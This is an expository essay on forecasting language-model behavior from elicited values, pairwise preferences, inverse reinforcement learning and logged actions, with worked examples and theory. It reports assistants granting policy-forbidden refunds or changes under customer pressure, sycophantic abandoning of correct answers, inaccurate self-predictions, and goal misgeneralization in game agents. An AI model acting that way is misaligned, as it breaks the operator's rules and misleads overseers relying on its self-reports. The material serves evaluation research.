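# Forecasting AI Behavior from Elicited Values and from Sampled Actions

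## Two ways to forecast what a model will do

Large language models now do much of their work as agents that call software tools, change records and deal with customers over many steps, often with nobody monitoring them. Before release, developers run behavioral evaluations, recording what a model does in a set of prepared situations. These cover at most a small part of what a deployed model will meet, so its behavior in other situations has to be forecast. One broad approach is to try to find out what the model values or pursues and infer its behavior from that, and the other is to set values aside and extrapolate from samples of what the model has done.

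### A task that nobody has run

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tests a model as an airline assistant that handles booking changes, using a setup built on the public benchmark τ²-bench. The model receives a policy of about 1,300 words and working tools that alter a reservation database. Another language model plays a customer who keeps demanding something the policy forbids. The software does not enforce the policy, so the forbidden change goes through if the assistant makes it. One episode can run to 40 steps. Tests like this are expensive to build and hard to get right. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that this is why developers may want to turn to the model's own account of itself.

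If the developer has not run the test, the easiest forecast uses stated values, meaning what a model says it values or would do when someone asks it directly, in a questionnaire or a general question. The developer asks how often the model would grant a refund that the policy rules out, the model answers "never", and the developer forecasts 0%. The forecast is good only if the answer describes this model rather than how assistants ought to behave, and if whatever produces the answer also governs what the model does at the fortieth step of an argument with a customer.

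Suppose also that the developer has logs of the same model working at a shop's returns desk. It granted forbidden refunds to 30 of 100 customers who kept insisting and to 2 of 100 who asked once. These logs are sampled actions, which are records of what a model did when someone ran it, used directly to make a forecast. Extrapolating from them gives a forecast that the model will grant forbidden refunds to about 30% of insistent airline customers.

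The forecaster can also use the same logs to predict behavior from an inferred goal, which is an objective (a reward, utility or cost function) fitted to observed behavior. One objective that fits is "keep the customer satisfied, even against the rules". The forecaster then asks what would serve that objective at the airline, where the assistant can transfer the customer to a human, which it couldn't do at the shop. If a transfer would satisfy most customers, the goal implies many transfers and few violations. The extrapolation still gives a 30% violation rate, because the logs contain no transfers.

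### What the assumption of a goal adds

Both forecasts from the logs use the same data, but one also assumes that the model has a goal and picks its actions for their consequences. This assumption lets the forecast cover options that never appeared in the logs, since a goal has implications for those too. It also adds a way to be wrong, because several goals usually fit the same logs. For example, wanting the conversation to end would explain the shop's logs about as well.

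Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between these two readings into a calculation. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people explain some systems by their mechanics and others by beliefs and desires. A "device", in their terms, is a direct mapping from inputs to outputs. An "agent" is a system that an observer describes by the function it optimizes. Each candidate device gives the observed behavior some probability, and the weighted average over all of them is $M_d$. The weighted average over all candidate goals is $M_g$. With even odds at the start, Bayes' rule gives

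$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behavior}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

If the goals give the observed path an average probability of 0.004 and the devices 0.001, the system is an agent with probability 0.8. That probability depends on which candidates the observer chose and how the observer weighted them. In Orseau and colleagues' toy grid world, a triangle moves among walls and four colored balloons, and each balloon is one possible goal. A deterministic device needs an action for each of 24 combinations of last move and cell ahead, so there are more than 10¹⁴ possible devices. A short route to the red balloon is therefore simple to explain with a goal, while creeping along the walls is more naturally explained by a device.

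Dennett's thermostat is a borderline case, because a mechanical rule ("if the room is colder than the setting, start heating") and a goal ("keep the room near the setting") describe it about equally simply. In an ordinary house, both lead to the same forecast. The forecasts differ if someone rewires the switch so that it starts an air conditioner. Going by the mechanical rule, we would expect the thermostat to chill a cold room further; going by the goal, we would expect it to leave the switch alone. Anyone who knows thermostats would expect the first. For the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, the mechanical description is a huge list of weights and the goal is just to win. Knowing that goal helps a weak player very little in predicting the next move, but a good deal in predicting who will win.

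Fitting a goal also requires assumptions about how the agent turns its values into actions. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had models play games in which they could contribute tokens for a shared benefit. A low contribution could mean that the model gives little weight to its partner's payoff, looks only one round ahead, or discounts later rounds. The researchers therefore estimated the weights and the planning limits together.

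Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a reward function that would explain an agent's behavior. Statistical models of choice from economics can do a similar job. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for its probabilities and its decision, then fit the cost function that best explains the decision.

### Where pairwise preferences sit

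Much of the evidence comes from forced choices between two outcomes, which are neither general questions about values nor records of work. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) show a model two possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property, and ask which it would prefer. The model may reply only with the letter for its choice.

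Researchers disagree about what to call such picks. Mazeika and colleagues call them stated preferences, as do Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method but calls them revealed preferences. In that paper, the model chooses which of the offered tasks to complete, so its pick is at least a little closer to an action.

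Other papers distinguish stated from revealed preferences by whether the question is abstract or concrete. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) treats the answer to a question of principle as a stated preference (should language models avoid gender stereotypes about occupations?) and the choice in a particular case as a revealed preference (is the engineer who walked into the room "he" or "she"?). *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) also elicits stated preferences by pairwise comparison, but between abstract values such as truthfulness and privacy, and it elicits revealed preferences through written moral dilemmas. Economists would class most of these as stated preferences. Columbia Public Health's *Discrete Choice Model and Analysis* counts any choice between hypothetical options that an investigator presents as stated preference data, which would include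 the dilemmas.

Pairwise preferences are the choices a model makes when asked which of two outcomes or entities it prefers, with nothing depending on the answer. Revealed preferences are priorities that a researcher infers from a model's choices in concrete cases, not from what it says about itself. A written dilemma can reveal preferences in this sense, although much less is at stake than when a model works in a live reservation database.

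### From picks to numbers

Models do not always give the same answer when the order or framing of the options changes, so researchers ask repeatedly and treat the share of picks as a probability. They then give each option a number, its fitted utility, so that differences between the numbers reproduce how often the model picks one option over another. In the Bradley–Terry form,

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

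Equal utilities give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every utility leaves these probabilities unchanged.

Suppose a model picks a children's hospital over a library in 73% of trials, and the library over a yacht race in 73%. Utilities of 2, 1 and 0 fit both results. The hospital and the yacht race then differ by 2, so the forecast is that the model will pick the hospital over the yacht race in 88% of trials, although nobody has shown it that pair.

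The Thurstonian form, which Mazeika and colleagues use, treats each option's utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², as if the model drew a fresh value at every comparison:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With equal variances, the hospital beats the yacht race 89% of the time, which is nearly the same answer. The form also allows for options on which the model is erratic. When the means differ by 1, the option with the higher mean wins 76% of the time if both variances are 1, and 92% if both are 0.25.

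Forecasting from inferred goals requires a rule that handles more than two actions. The Boltzmann rule, which Abels and colleagues use, gives action $a$ a probability proportional to $e^{\beta q_a}$, where $q_a$ is the utility that the action should lead to and β measures how closely choices follow those values. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and at high β the model nearly always chooses the best one. With two actions the rule reduces to Bradley–Terry with the utility gap multiplied by β. Doubling all the utilities while halving β leaves every forecast unchanged, so the data cannot distinguish strong preferences from consistent choosing. Abels and colleagues therefore fix the overall size of the weights. They also note that the rule, which describes a pattern in the choices, does not require the model to compute any such values internally.

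### Scoring a forecast

The usual score for predicting picks is held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions on cases that the researchers kept out of the fitting. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models on four sets of outcomes and predicted held-out picks with a mean accuracy of 0.944, where random guessing would give 0.5. Near-copies of the test cases must also stay out of the fitting data, so Abels and colleagues keep all repetitions of a scenario on the same side of the split.

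Many behaviors are measured as rates, and a good forecast tracks how the rate changes from one situation to the next. One evaluation in Blandfort and Pawar measures sycophancy, here a model's tendency to give way to a user who is wrong. The model answers questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 academic subjects, and the user then insists on a different answer. The rate for each subject is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons. The forecaster predicts these rates and is scored by the Pearson correlation *r* between predicted and measured rates, which is 1 when they rise and fall exactly in step and around 0 when they are unrelated. Llama-3.3-70B predicted a rate of 0% for itself for every subject. Correlation is undefined when the predictions are all the same, so Blandfort and Pawar score this case as zero.

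Correlation doesn't show how far forecasts are from the measured rates. Forecasts of 5, 10 and 15% correlate perfectly with measured rates of 45, 50 and 55%, but each is 40 percentage points too low. A developer who needs to know how often something will happen also needs the mean absolute error and the signed bias, which shows whether the forecasts are too high or too low on average.

Measured rates also contain sampling error. A rate of 30% from 20 questions has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. If the true rates also vary between subjects with a standard deviation of 10 points, half the variance in the measured rates is noise. Even a forecaster who knew every true rate could then expect a correlation of only √0.5, or about 0.71, with the measured rates. This maximum expected score is called the noise ceiling, and a correlation of 0.35 is about half of it. Blandfort and Pawar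 discard measurements whose ceiling is below 0.71, because a low score on them could just mean that there was nothing stable to predict.

A forecaster can still get a decent correlation just from knowing how AI models behave in general. If most models hold firm on arithmetic and give way on moral questions, anyone who knows that will do fairly well on a model they have never seen. The cross-model mean is a forecast for one model made only from the average measured behavior of other models. For Llama-3.3-70B on sycophancy, it reached a correlation of +0.37. Blandfort and Pawar use the same comparison across nine evaluations to separate what models share from what is particular to one of them. The mean can only be calculated if someone has run other models in the situation at issue, so it isn't available for an airline task that nobody has run on any model.

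Predicting which model is riskier is different from predicting in which situations a given model is riskier. Suppose model P breaks the airline's policy for 5% of refund demands and 15% of upgrade demands, while model Q does so for 40% and 20%. Knowing that Q is riskier for both kinds of demand helps in choosing between the models, but not in deciding where to put human reviewers, who should watch upgrades for P and refunds for Q. Slama and colleagues make this point about an earlier study that measured a correlation across models. They measured correlations within each model, across 72 entities that the model ranked by preference. A study can find a strong correlation of one kind and none of the other, so a reader who is told that "values predict behavior" also needs to know which kind the study found.

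### How far the forecast has to reach

The narrowest forecasts cover the same kind of question, with new pairs of outcomes in a familiar format. The 0.944 that Zhou and Ackerman report is for this kind of forecast, and the unseen pair of hospital and yacht race is another example.

The same preferences might still matter when a model has to produce something other than a choice. Zhou and Ackerman told their models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. The model had ranked that outcome either high or low. Blind judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome in 51.2% of the comparisons they could decide, which is indistinguishable from chance. The 0.944 came from the same models and fitted utilities.

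A forecast extends farthest when it covers a new situation, also called out of distribution. Such a situation differs in kind from those used to make the forecast, for instance because the stakes, the available actions or the pressure from other parties have no counterpart in the data. Going from a questionnaire to 40 steps with an angry customer is one example. There is no sharp line between a new situation and a different task. Moving from the returns desk to the airline may count as a different task as long as customers want similar things and the assistant can respond in similar ways. But if the assistant can now transfer the customer to a human, which it could never do at the shop, the old frequencies no longer cover all its options. The forecaster then has to rely on some view of the model's goals or test the model in the new situation.

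## What inverse reinforcement learning can recover, and when it carries over

The main argument for inferring a goal is that it also covers options missing from the logs. This argument is about as old as inverse reinforcement learning. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set out the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. They call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

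A reward function assigns a number to each possible outcome. A policy specifies how to act in every situation. For a board game, the policy is enormous, but the reward function fits on one line (1 for a win, 0 otherwise). If the rules change, a player who knows the reward function can work out the new best moves, while a player who has only memorized the old moves will keep making them.

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assumed that an expert, such as a human driver, maximizes a weighted sum of known features. This assumption makes the description compact, because the observer has to find only the weights. For a driver, the features might be speed, distance to the next car and time in the right-hand lane. The same few weights would apply on a road the driver has never used, provided the weights are right and the list of features is complete.

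### Which rewards fit the behavior

An environment consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s'|s,a)$ giving the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. A policy $\pi$ picks an action in each state. It is optimal for a reward function $R$ if no other policy has a higher expected total discounted reward. In reinforcement learning, the task is to find an optimal $\pi$ given the environment and $R$, while in inverse reinforcement learning it is to find every $R$ that would make a given $\pi$ optimal in that environment.

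Ng and Russell found an exact answer, which Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate for rewards that depend only on the state. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

Here $P_a$ is the table of transition probabilities when the agent takes action $a$ everywhere, and $P_\pi$ is the same table when it follows its policy. The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ gives the value of each state, which is the discounted total reward the agent collects from there on. The inequality holds when switching to $a$ in any state would lead to no more value than following the policy. Each inequality is linear in $R$, so the rewards that fit usually form a region, and the observer needs some way to choose one of them.

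The region always contains $R = 0$, because an agent that is indifferent to everything may do anything. If $R$ fits, so does $\alpha R + c$ for any positive $\alpha$ and any constant $c$. Rescaling a reward only changes its units, and adding a constant gives the agent the same bonus wherever it goes, so neither changes behavior in any environment. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity representational. They call the ambiguity that matters to a forecaster experimental. It arises when two rewards both fit what the agent did in the observed environment but would make it act differently in another.

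### A coin next to a wall

A corridor has eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10, with a coin in cell 10 and a wall just past it. An agent starts in cell 5 and always runs right. This behavior fits the goal "get the coin", with a reward of 1 in the coin's cell, and the goal "reach the wall", with a reward of 1 in cell 10. It also fits any mixture with weight $w$ on the coin and $1-w$ on the wall, because both rewards arrive in the same cell and their weighted sum is 1.

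If the coin is moved to cell 2, it is three steps to the agent's left, and the wall is still five steps to the agent's right. If the episode ends at the first reward and γ is 0.9, the agent should go left when $w \cdot 0.9^3$ exceeds $(1-w) \cdot 0.9^5$, that is, when $w$ is above about 0.45. The recorded runs contain no information about $w$, and more runs like them wouldn't add any.

| Level | Forecast from "get the coin" | Forecast from "reach the wall" | Forecast from the copied policy |
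|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the right-hand wall (observed) | right | right | right |
| Coin moved to the agent's left | left | right | right |
| Mirror image, with coin and end wall both on the left | left | left | right |

The mirrored level is the best case for inferring goals. Both goals lead to the same behavior there, so the forecaster doesn't need to know which is correct, and that behavior differs from the copied policy's. When the coin is moved instead, picking the wrong goal gives a wrong forecast, and copying is right only if the agent is trying to reach the wall.

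Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) later tested a version of this example with trained networks in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), in which the character starts at the far left and the only source of reward is a coin at the far right. After training agents on these levels, they put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on.

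"Reach the wall" was also wrong. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going in all 114 cases where it got that far. Yet the network's critic, which estimates how good a state is, gave its highest values just before the wall. A forecaster who considered only the coin and the wall as possible goals could have predicted the moved-coin result correctly but failed to predict this one. For this agent, "move right" does little more than describe the copied policy.

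The training data can also fit several goals equally well, so that which one the agent learns depends entirely on the learning algorithm's inductive biases. In one of their mazes, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. The test maze offered a yellow gem and a red line, and the agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it generalized by color rather than shape. An observer could not have predicted this from the agent's behavior in training.

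Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably when it was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the basic failure and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to pursue coins anywhere.

A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), also showed how easily a success rate can overstate an agent's interest in coins. A standard agent trained with the coin at the right got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, since the coin is often on the way. The small difference could come just from better dodging of monsters and lava. Another agent, trained with a method called ACE that kept learning on the test levels without reward information, went back for a coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

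These results come from small networks playing arcade levels several years ago. They show that a capable agent can have a goal that its training record does not reveal, but not how often this happens in language models.

### Ambiguity that appears only after a change

A coin and a wall are easy to tell apart once someone thinks of both. Other ambiguities are built into the mathematics. Give every state an arbitrary number Φ(s), and change the reward for each move to

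$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The added terms cancel along any path, except for one that depends only on where the path began, so they don't change how the agent should rank its choices. Adding these terms is called potential shaping, and it only moves reward earlier or later.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that if an agent follows the Boltzmann rule, even a perfect record of its action probabilities determines its reward only up to two kinds of change. One is potential shaping, and the other shifts reward among the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same, because all the remaining rewards rank every policy in the same order.

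This kind of reward adjustment stops being harmless when the discount factor changes. Suppose an agent can go from A to C directly or through B, and we add 90 to the reward for the step from A to B and subtract 100 from the reward for the step from B to C. With γ = 0.9, the detour gains 90 and loses 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the adjustments cancel. With γ = 0.8, it gains 90 and loses 80, leaving a net bonus of 10. With larger numbers, the bonus could outweigh everything else the agent cares about.

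A change in how actions work can do the same. In an example from Skalse and Abate, an agent on a slippery grid that tries to go right ends up directly right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions slip in the same way. One reward function consistent with trying to go right gives 1 for any rightward result and −1 for any leftward one. Another gives −1 for landing directly right and 2 for each of the two diagonals, with the signs reversed on the left. Trying to go right averages 1 under both, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. If the ground dries, so that the agent always lands where it aims, the best move is right under the first reward function and left under the second.

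Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen after any change in the transition function, however small, and after any change in the discount factor if actions make a difference. On their scale, where 0 means that two rewards order policies identically and 1 is the greatest possible distance, rewards that fit the old behavior can be 1 apart in the new environment. That is the worst case, though, and a reward that pays −1 for landing on the right and 2 for landing just above or below it would be a strange one for an agent to have. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state and the action, and not on where the agent lands, rules out the slippery example. But a forecaster may use such a restriction only if the agent's real goal obeys it.

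### Wrong assumptions about the agent's rationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no one can uniquely split a policy into a reward and a planning method from observation alone. For example, an agent that runs to coins may want coins and be good at getting them, or it may hate coins and be perfectly bad at avoiding them. Observing the agent in more environments does not resolve this ambiguity, and neither does preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add assumptions about what the agent wants or how it reasons, which cannot be inferred from its behavior.

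This is a bigger problem for giving the agent what it wants than for predicting what it will do. The competent coin lover and the incompetent coin hater go to the coin in every environment, so the forecast is the same for both. Forecasts go wrong when the observer assumes the wrong planning method. Suppose an agent looks only three steps ahead and therefore walks away from a large coin five steps away. An observer who assumes full foresight will conclude that the agent doesn't value large coins and predict that it will ignore one right next to it. That conclusion fits all the behavior already recorded, so the mistake shows up only when the distances change.

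According to Skalse and Abate, how much error inverse reinforcement learning can tolerate depends on what the observer assumes about how the agent chooses. If the observer assumes perfect optimality, the method tolerates no departure from it. If the observer assumes the Boltzmann model and needs only the best policy, it is enough that the agent's most likely action in each state is the optimal one. If the observer needs the correct ranking of all policies, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong β (how closely choices follow values), which just rescales the fitted reward.

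Under any of the standard models, even a slightly wrong discount factor or transition function can produce large errors in the inferred reward. Small errors in the observed policy can do the same, and an observer who estimates action probabilities from a limited number of runs will always make some. These are also worst-case results. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) in which wrong models of the agent did cause large errors, but better models reduced them. Improving the model of the agent is therefore worthwhile, though no one can guarantee how much a given improvement will help.

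### Watching the agent in several environments

We can test whether an agent is pursuing the coin or the wall by moving the coin and watching where the agent goes. Amin and Singh turned this idea into a procedure and showed that an experimenter who can freely design environments needs very few of them.

Their procedure first finds the agent's best and worst states. It pairs up the states and lets the agent stay in one or move to the other, which shows the one it prefers. One environment can hold all the pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates. For every other state, the experimenter then lets the agent choose between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. Adjusting α until the agent is indifferent puts the state on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of environments grows only as $O(\log(d/\varepsilon))$,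 where $d$ is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, the halving takes about 7 environments to find the best state, 7 to find the worst and 7 for the gambles, or about 21 in all.

Few experimenters have that much control, so Amin and Singh also tried a case where they could only build walls in a 10 × 10 maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the error in the worst-estimated square was above 5 even in the best of many attempts. After 25 mazes, each chosen to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible, it was 0.27. With 25 randomly drawn mazes, it was 0.97 at best. Choosing the mazes well helped, but most of the gain came from using more than one.

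Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked when two given environments are enough. They assume that the agent maximizes reward plus a bonus, weighted by λ, for keeping its actions varied. The reward must then have the form

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

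where $v$ can be any function of the state. One environment thus leaves $|S|$ free numbers, one for each state, and this is potential shaping again. A second environment gives another expression for the same reward, with its own $v$, and the two have to match for every state and action. For environment $i$ and action $a$, let $B^i_a = I - \gamma_i T^i_a$, and let $B^i$ be these matrices stacked on top of one another for all the actions. The observer can recover the reward, up to an added constant, if and only if

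$$\text{rank}\,\begin{pmatrix} B^1 & B^2 \end{pmatrix} = 2|S| - 1$$

The two environments must differ enough that the matching equations determine everything except the constant. Rolland and colleagues met this condition in a grid of 100 squares just by making the agent slip more in one environment than in the other.

A forecaster can often manage with less. Suppose that the aim is only to know what the agent will do in a third environment. Any reward that fits the first two will give the best policy in the third if and only if

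$$\text{rank}\begin{pmatrix} B^1 & B^2 & 0 \\ B^1 & 0 & B^3 \end{pmatrix} = \text{rank}\begin{pmatrix} B^1 & B^2 \end{pmatrix} + |S|$$

The third environment adds $|S|$ unknowns. If the rank rises by exactly $|S|$, the new equations determine those unknowns but rule out none of the rewards that fit the first two environments. The observer would then learn nothing new about the agent's reward by watching it in the third environment, so the forecast is safe without that observation. If the rank rises by more, some reward fits both observed environments but gives a wrong forecast for the third. The mirrored corridor is an example of the safe case, since the coin and the wall remain indistinguishable there.

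We can sometimes predict an agent's behavior in a new environment even when we can't identify its reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that if some part of the state changes regardless of what the agent does, such as the weather, no number of environments is enough to identify the reward. But in a windy grid of 400 states, they found that four environments with different winds were enough to determine the agent's best policy under any other wind distribution. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, observing the firm under productivity shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04 let them predict its behavior under shocks of 0.6. They could identify the reward itself only when they assumed, as Abbeel and Ng did, that it was a weighted sum of a few known features.

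This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's result. Rolland and colleagues let the reward depend only on the state and the action, which rules out the slippery-grid trick. They also assume that the observer knows the discount factors and has either the exact transition probabilities or good estimates of them. They work out how accurate those estimates must be to check the first rank condition. Their guarantee covers particular third environments that pass the test, whereas Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that holds under any change.

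When an environment fails the test, the forecaster can still find out how much is at stake. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, keep the whole set of rewards that fit and choose the plan whose worst loss over that set is smallest:

$$\min_{x}\,\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\,\big[J^*(r;p') - J^x(r;p')\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards that fit, $p'$ the new dynamics, $J^x$ the return from plan $x$, and $J^*$ the highest return any plan could get. The goal was to find a plan that works, not to predict behavior, but a forecaster can use the same set. The ambiguity doesn't matter if all the rewards in the set lead to the same action, but if some lead to left and others to right, the forecast has to include both.

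### Which assumptions a language model breaks

Checking the rank conditions requires a list of states and the matrices $T^i_a$. For a language model working as an agent, the state is at least the whole conversation so far, so almost no state occurs twice, and the transitions include whatever the customer types next. Nobody can write those matrices down or compute their rank. A researcher can replace the conversation with a few features, such as whether the customer has insisted and whether the refund is forbidden. People who fit objectives to language models in small games and single decisions in effect do this. The theory then applies to the simplified problem, and it carries over to the real one only if the features include everything the model responds to.

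The theory also assumes that the reward $r$ is the same in every environment. With a language model, changing the environment usually means changing the prompt, which can change the model's goal as well as its options. If the assistant behaves differently at the airline, the observer can't tell whether it has the same goal but different options, or whether the airline's instructions gave it a new goal. This seems to be the most damaging mismatch with the theory, because a second environment helps only if the goal stays fixed.

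The assumed link between reward and policy doesn't hold neatly either. If a model's choice changes when someone swaps the order of the options, a reward defined over outcomes can't represent that, because the order makes no difference to the outcome. There is also no discount factor γ to look up. Skalse and Abate point out that even in ordinary reinforcement learning it is often hard to establish afterwards which discount factor produced a given policy, and they show that a slight error in it can be fatal to the inference. The conditions also assume that the agent knows how its environment works, and an observer who doesn't know what the model believes about its environment faces different limits.

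Language models suit the theory better in one respect than the mice and drivers Amin and Singh had in mind. A tester can write almost any scenario, run the same model from the same point a thousand times, and often read the probabilities of its next words directly. Before release, a developer comes fairly close to having the freedom to design environments, which Amin and Singh thought unrealistic.

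That makes their basic idea usable even when the matrices are unavailable. The logs from the returns desk fit both "keep the customer satisfied" and "get the conversation over with." If the assistant also had a button that closes the chat, the two goals would lead to different actions when a customer is still complaining. A few dozen runs would probably distinguish the two goals. They would not reveal a third goal that nobody had listed, like that of the CoinRun agent that ran through the wall.

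## Theoretical limits on forecasting an agent from its behavior

Suppose a forecaster knows that the assistant at the returns desk wants only satisfied customers. Whether it will transfer an angry airline customer to a human still depends on whether it expects a transfer to satisfy that customer. The shop's logs contain no transfers, so the forecaster can't learn from them what the assistant expects. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) isolates this problem. It assumes the goal is known, which sets aside the ambiguity of rewards, and examines what remains unpredictable when the agent's beliefs about how the world works are unknown.

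### World models and what an observer can exclude

A structural causal model can represent an agent's beliefs. The model has observed variables $V$, hidden variables $U$, a probability distribution over the hidden variables, and a function for each observed variable that computes its value from other variables. The functions may not form loops. An intervention, written do($z$), replaces the function for a variable $Z$ with the constant $z$ and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Setting a variable to a value is different from observing that it has that value. For example, patients whose blood pressure is naturally low may differ in other ways from patients whose blood pressure was lowered by a drug.

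One such model, $M$, describes the real environment, and another, $\hat M$, describes the agent's beliefs. The agent chooses the decision $d$ with the highest expected utility $Y$, a number between 0 and 1, according to $\hat M$. The theory requires only that the agent act as if it had such a model. The agent is grounded in an environment if its beliefs about the results of every decision there are correct:

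$$P^{\hat M_d}(V) = P^{M_d}(V) \quad \text{for every } d$$

An AI trained for a long time in one environment might come close to this. The observer knows the same probabilities from records, in which every decision must appear at least some of the time.

The preference gap $\Delta_{d > d^*}$ is the expected utility of $d$ minus that of $d^*$ in the new situation, under the agent's model. Many models usually fit the records. If the gap is positive under every model that fits, the agent will not choose $d^*$. An agent is weakly predictable in a situation if the observer can exclude at least one decision in this way, and strongly predictable if the observer can exclude all but one. When there are only two decisions, weak and strong predictability are equivalent.

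### A medical AI and a second drug

In the paper's running example, an AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for a disease. The result also depends on the patient's blood pressure, which is either 0 or 1. Patients come in five equally common types, and neither the AI nor the observer can tell which type a patient is. The AI now has to treat patients who it knows are taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at 1. It might have either of two world models, A or B.

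| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | What works without the drug (A and B) | What works with the drug (A) | What works with the drug (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | treatment 1 | treatment 1 | treatment 1 |
| 2 | 0 | treatment 1 | neither | treatment 0 |
| 3 | 0 | treatment 0 | treatment 1 | treatment 0 |
| 4 | 1 | both | both | both |
| 5 | 0 | neither | treatment 1 | treatment 0 |
| Success rate, treatment 0 | | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
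| Success rate, treatment 1 | | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The models match on everything anyone has observed, and without the drug, treatment 1 is the better choice under both. With the drug, an AI with model A would still choose treatment 1, but one with model B would choose treatment 0.

To find the full range of possibilities, start with types 1 and 4. Their blood pressure is already 1, so the drug changes nothing for them. Treatment 1 works for both types and treatment 0 for one, which contributes 0.4 and 0.2 to the success rates. For the other 60% of patients, no record shows how either treatment works at blood pressure 1. In the worst case for treatment 1, it fails for all of them while treatment 0 works for all of them:

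$$\min \Delta_{1>0} = 0.4 - (0.2 + 0.6) = -0.4$$

That is model B. In the worst case for treatment 0, the roles are reversed:

$$\min \Delta_{0>1} = 0.2 - (0.4 + 0.6) = -0.8$$

Model A gives only −0.6 here because treatment 1 fails for type 2 in that model. A third model, in which treatment 1 works for everyone, gives −0.8. Both minimums are negative, so the observer can't exclude either treatment. The records help a little, since both minimums would be −1 without them.

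### Why the frequency of the new condition matters

Theorem 1 in Bellot and colleagues gives the general condition. Let $c$ be the context, meaning what the agent sees before it decides, and let $z$ be the value that the intervention sets. For decision $d$ in the old environment, let $q_d$ be the probability that $c$ and $z$ occur together, $s_d$ the average utility when they do, and $m_d$ the probability that $z$ does not occur. The observer can exclude $d^*$ if and only if some other decision $d$ satisfies

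$$\frac{s_d\,q_d}{q_d+m_d} > \frac{s_{d^*}\,q_{d^*}+m_{d^*}}{q_{d^*}+m_{d^*}}$$

The left side is the lowest expected utility that $d$ could have in any model that fits the records, and the right side is the highest that $d^*$ could have. Without a context, and if the decision doesn't affect $z$, the condition reduces to

$$s_d - s_{d^*} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

where $p = 1 - m$ is the share of past cases in which the new condition held anyway. In the medical example $p$ is 0.4, so the success rates would have to differ by more than 1.5, which is impossible. In fact the observer can never exclude anything if the condition held in half the cases or fewer. At $p$ = 0.9, a difference of 0.12 is enough. Among patients with blood pressure 1, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time. That difference of 0.5 would exclude treatment 0 if more than two-thirds of patients had had that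 blood pressure.

A detailed context makes exclusion harder. If the context and the new condition occur together in 5% of the records, exclusion requires the new condition to have held in more than 95% of all cases. For a language model that sees a whole conversation, hardly any context would meet this requirement.

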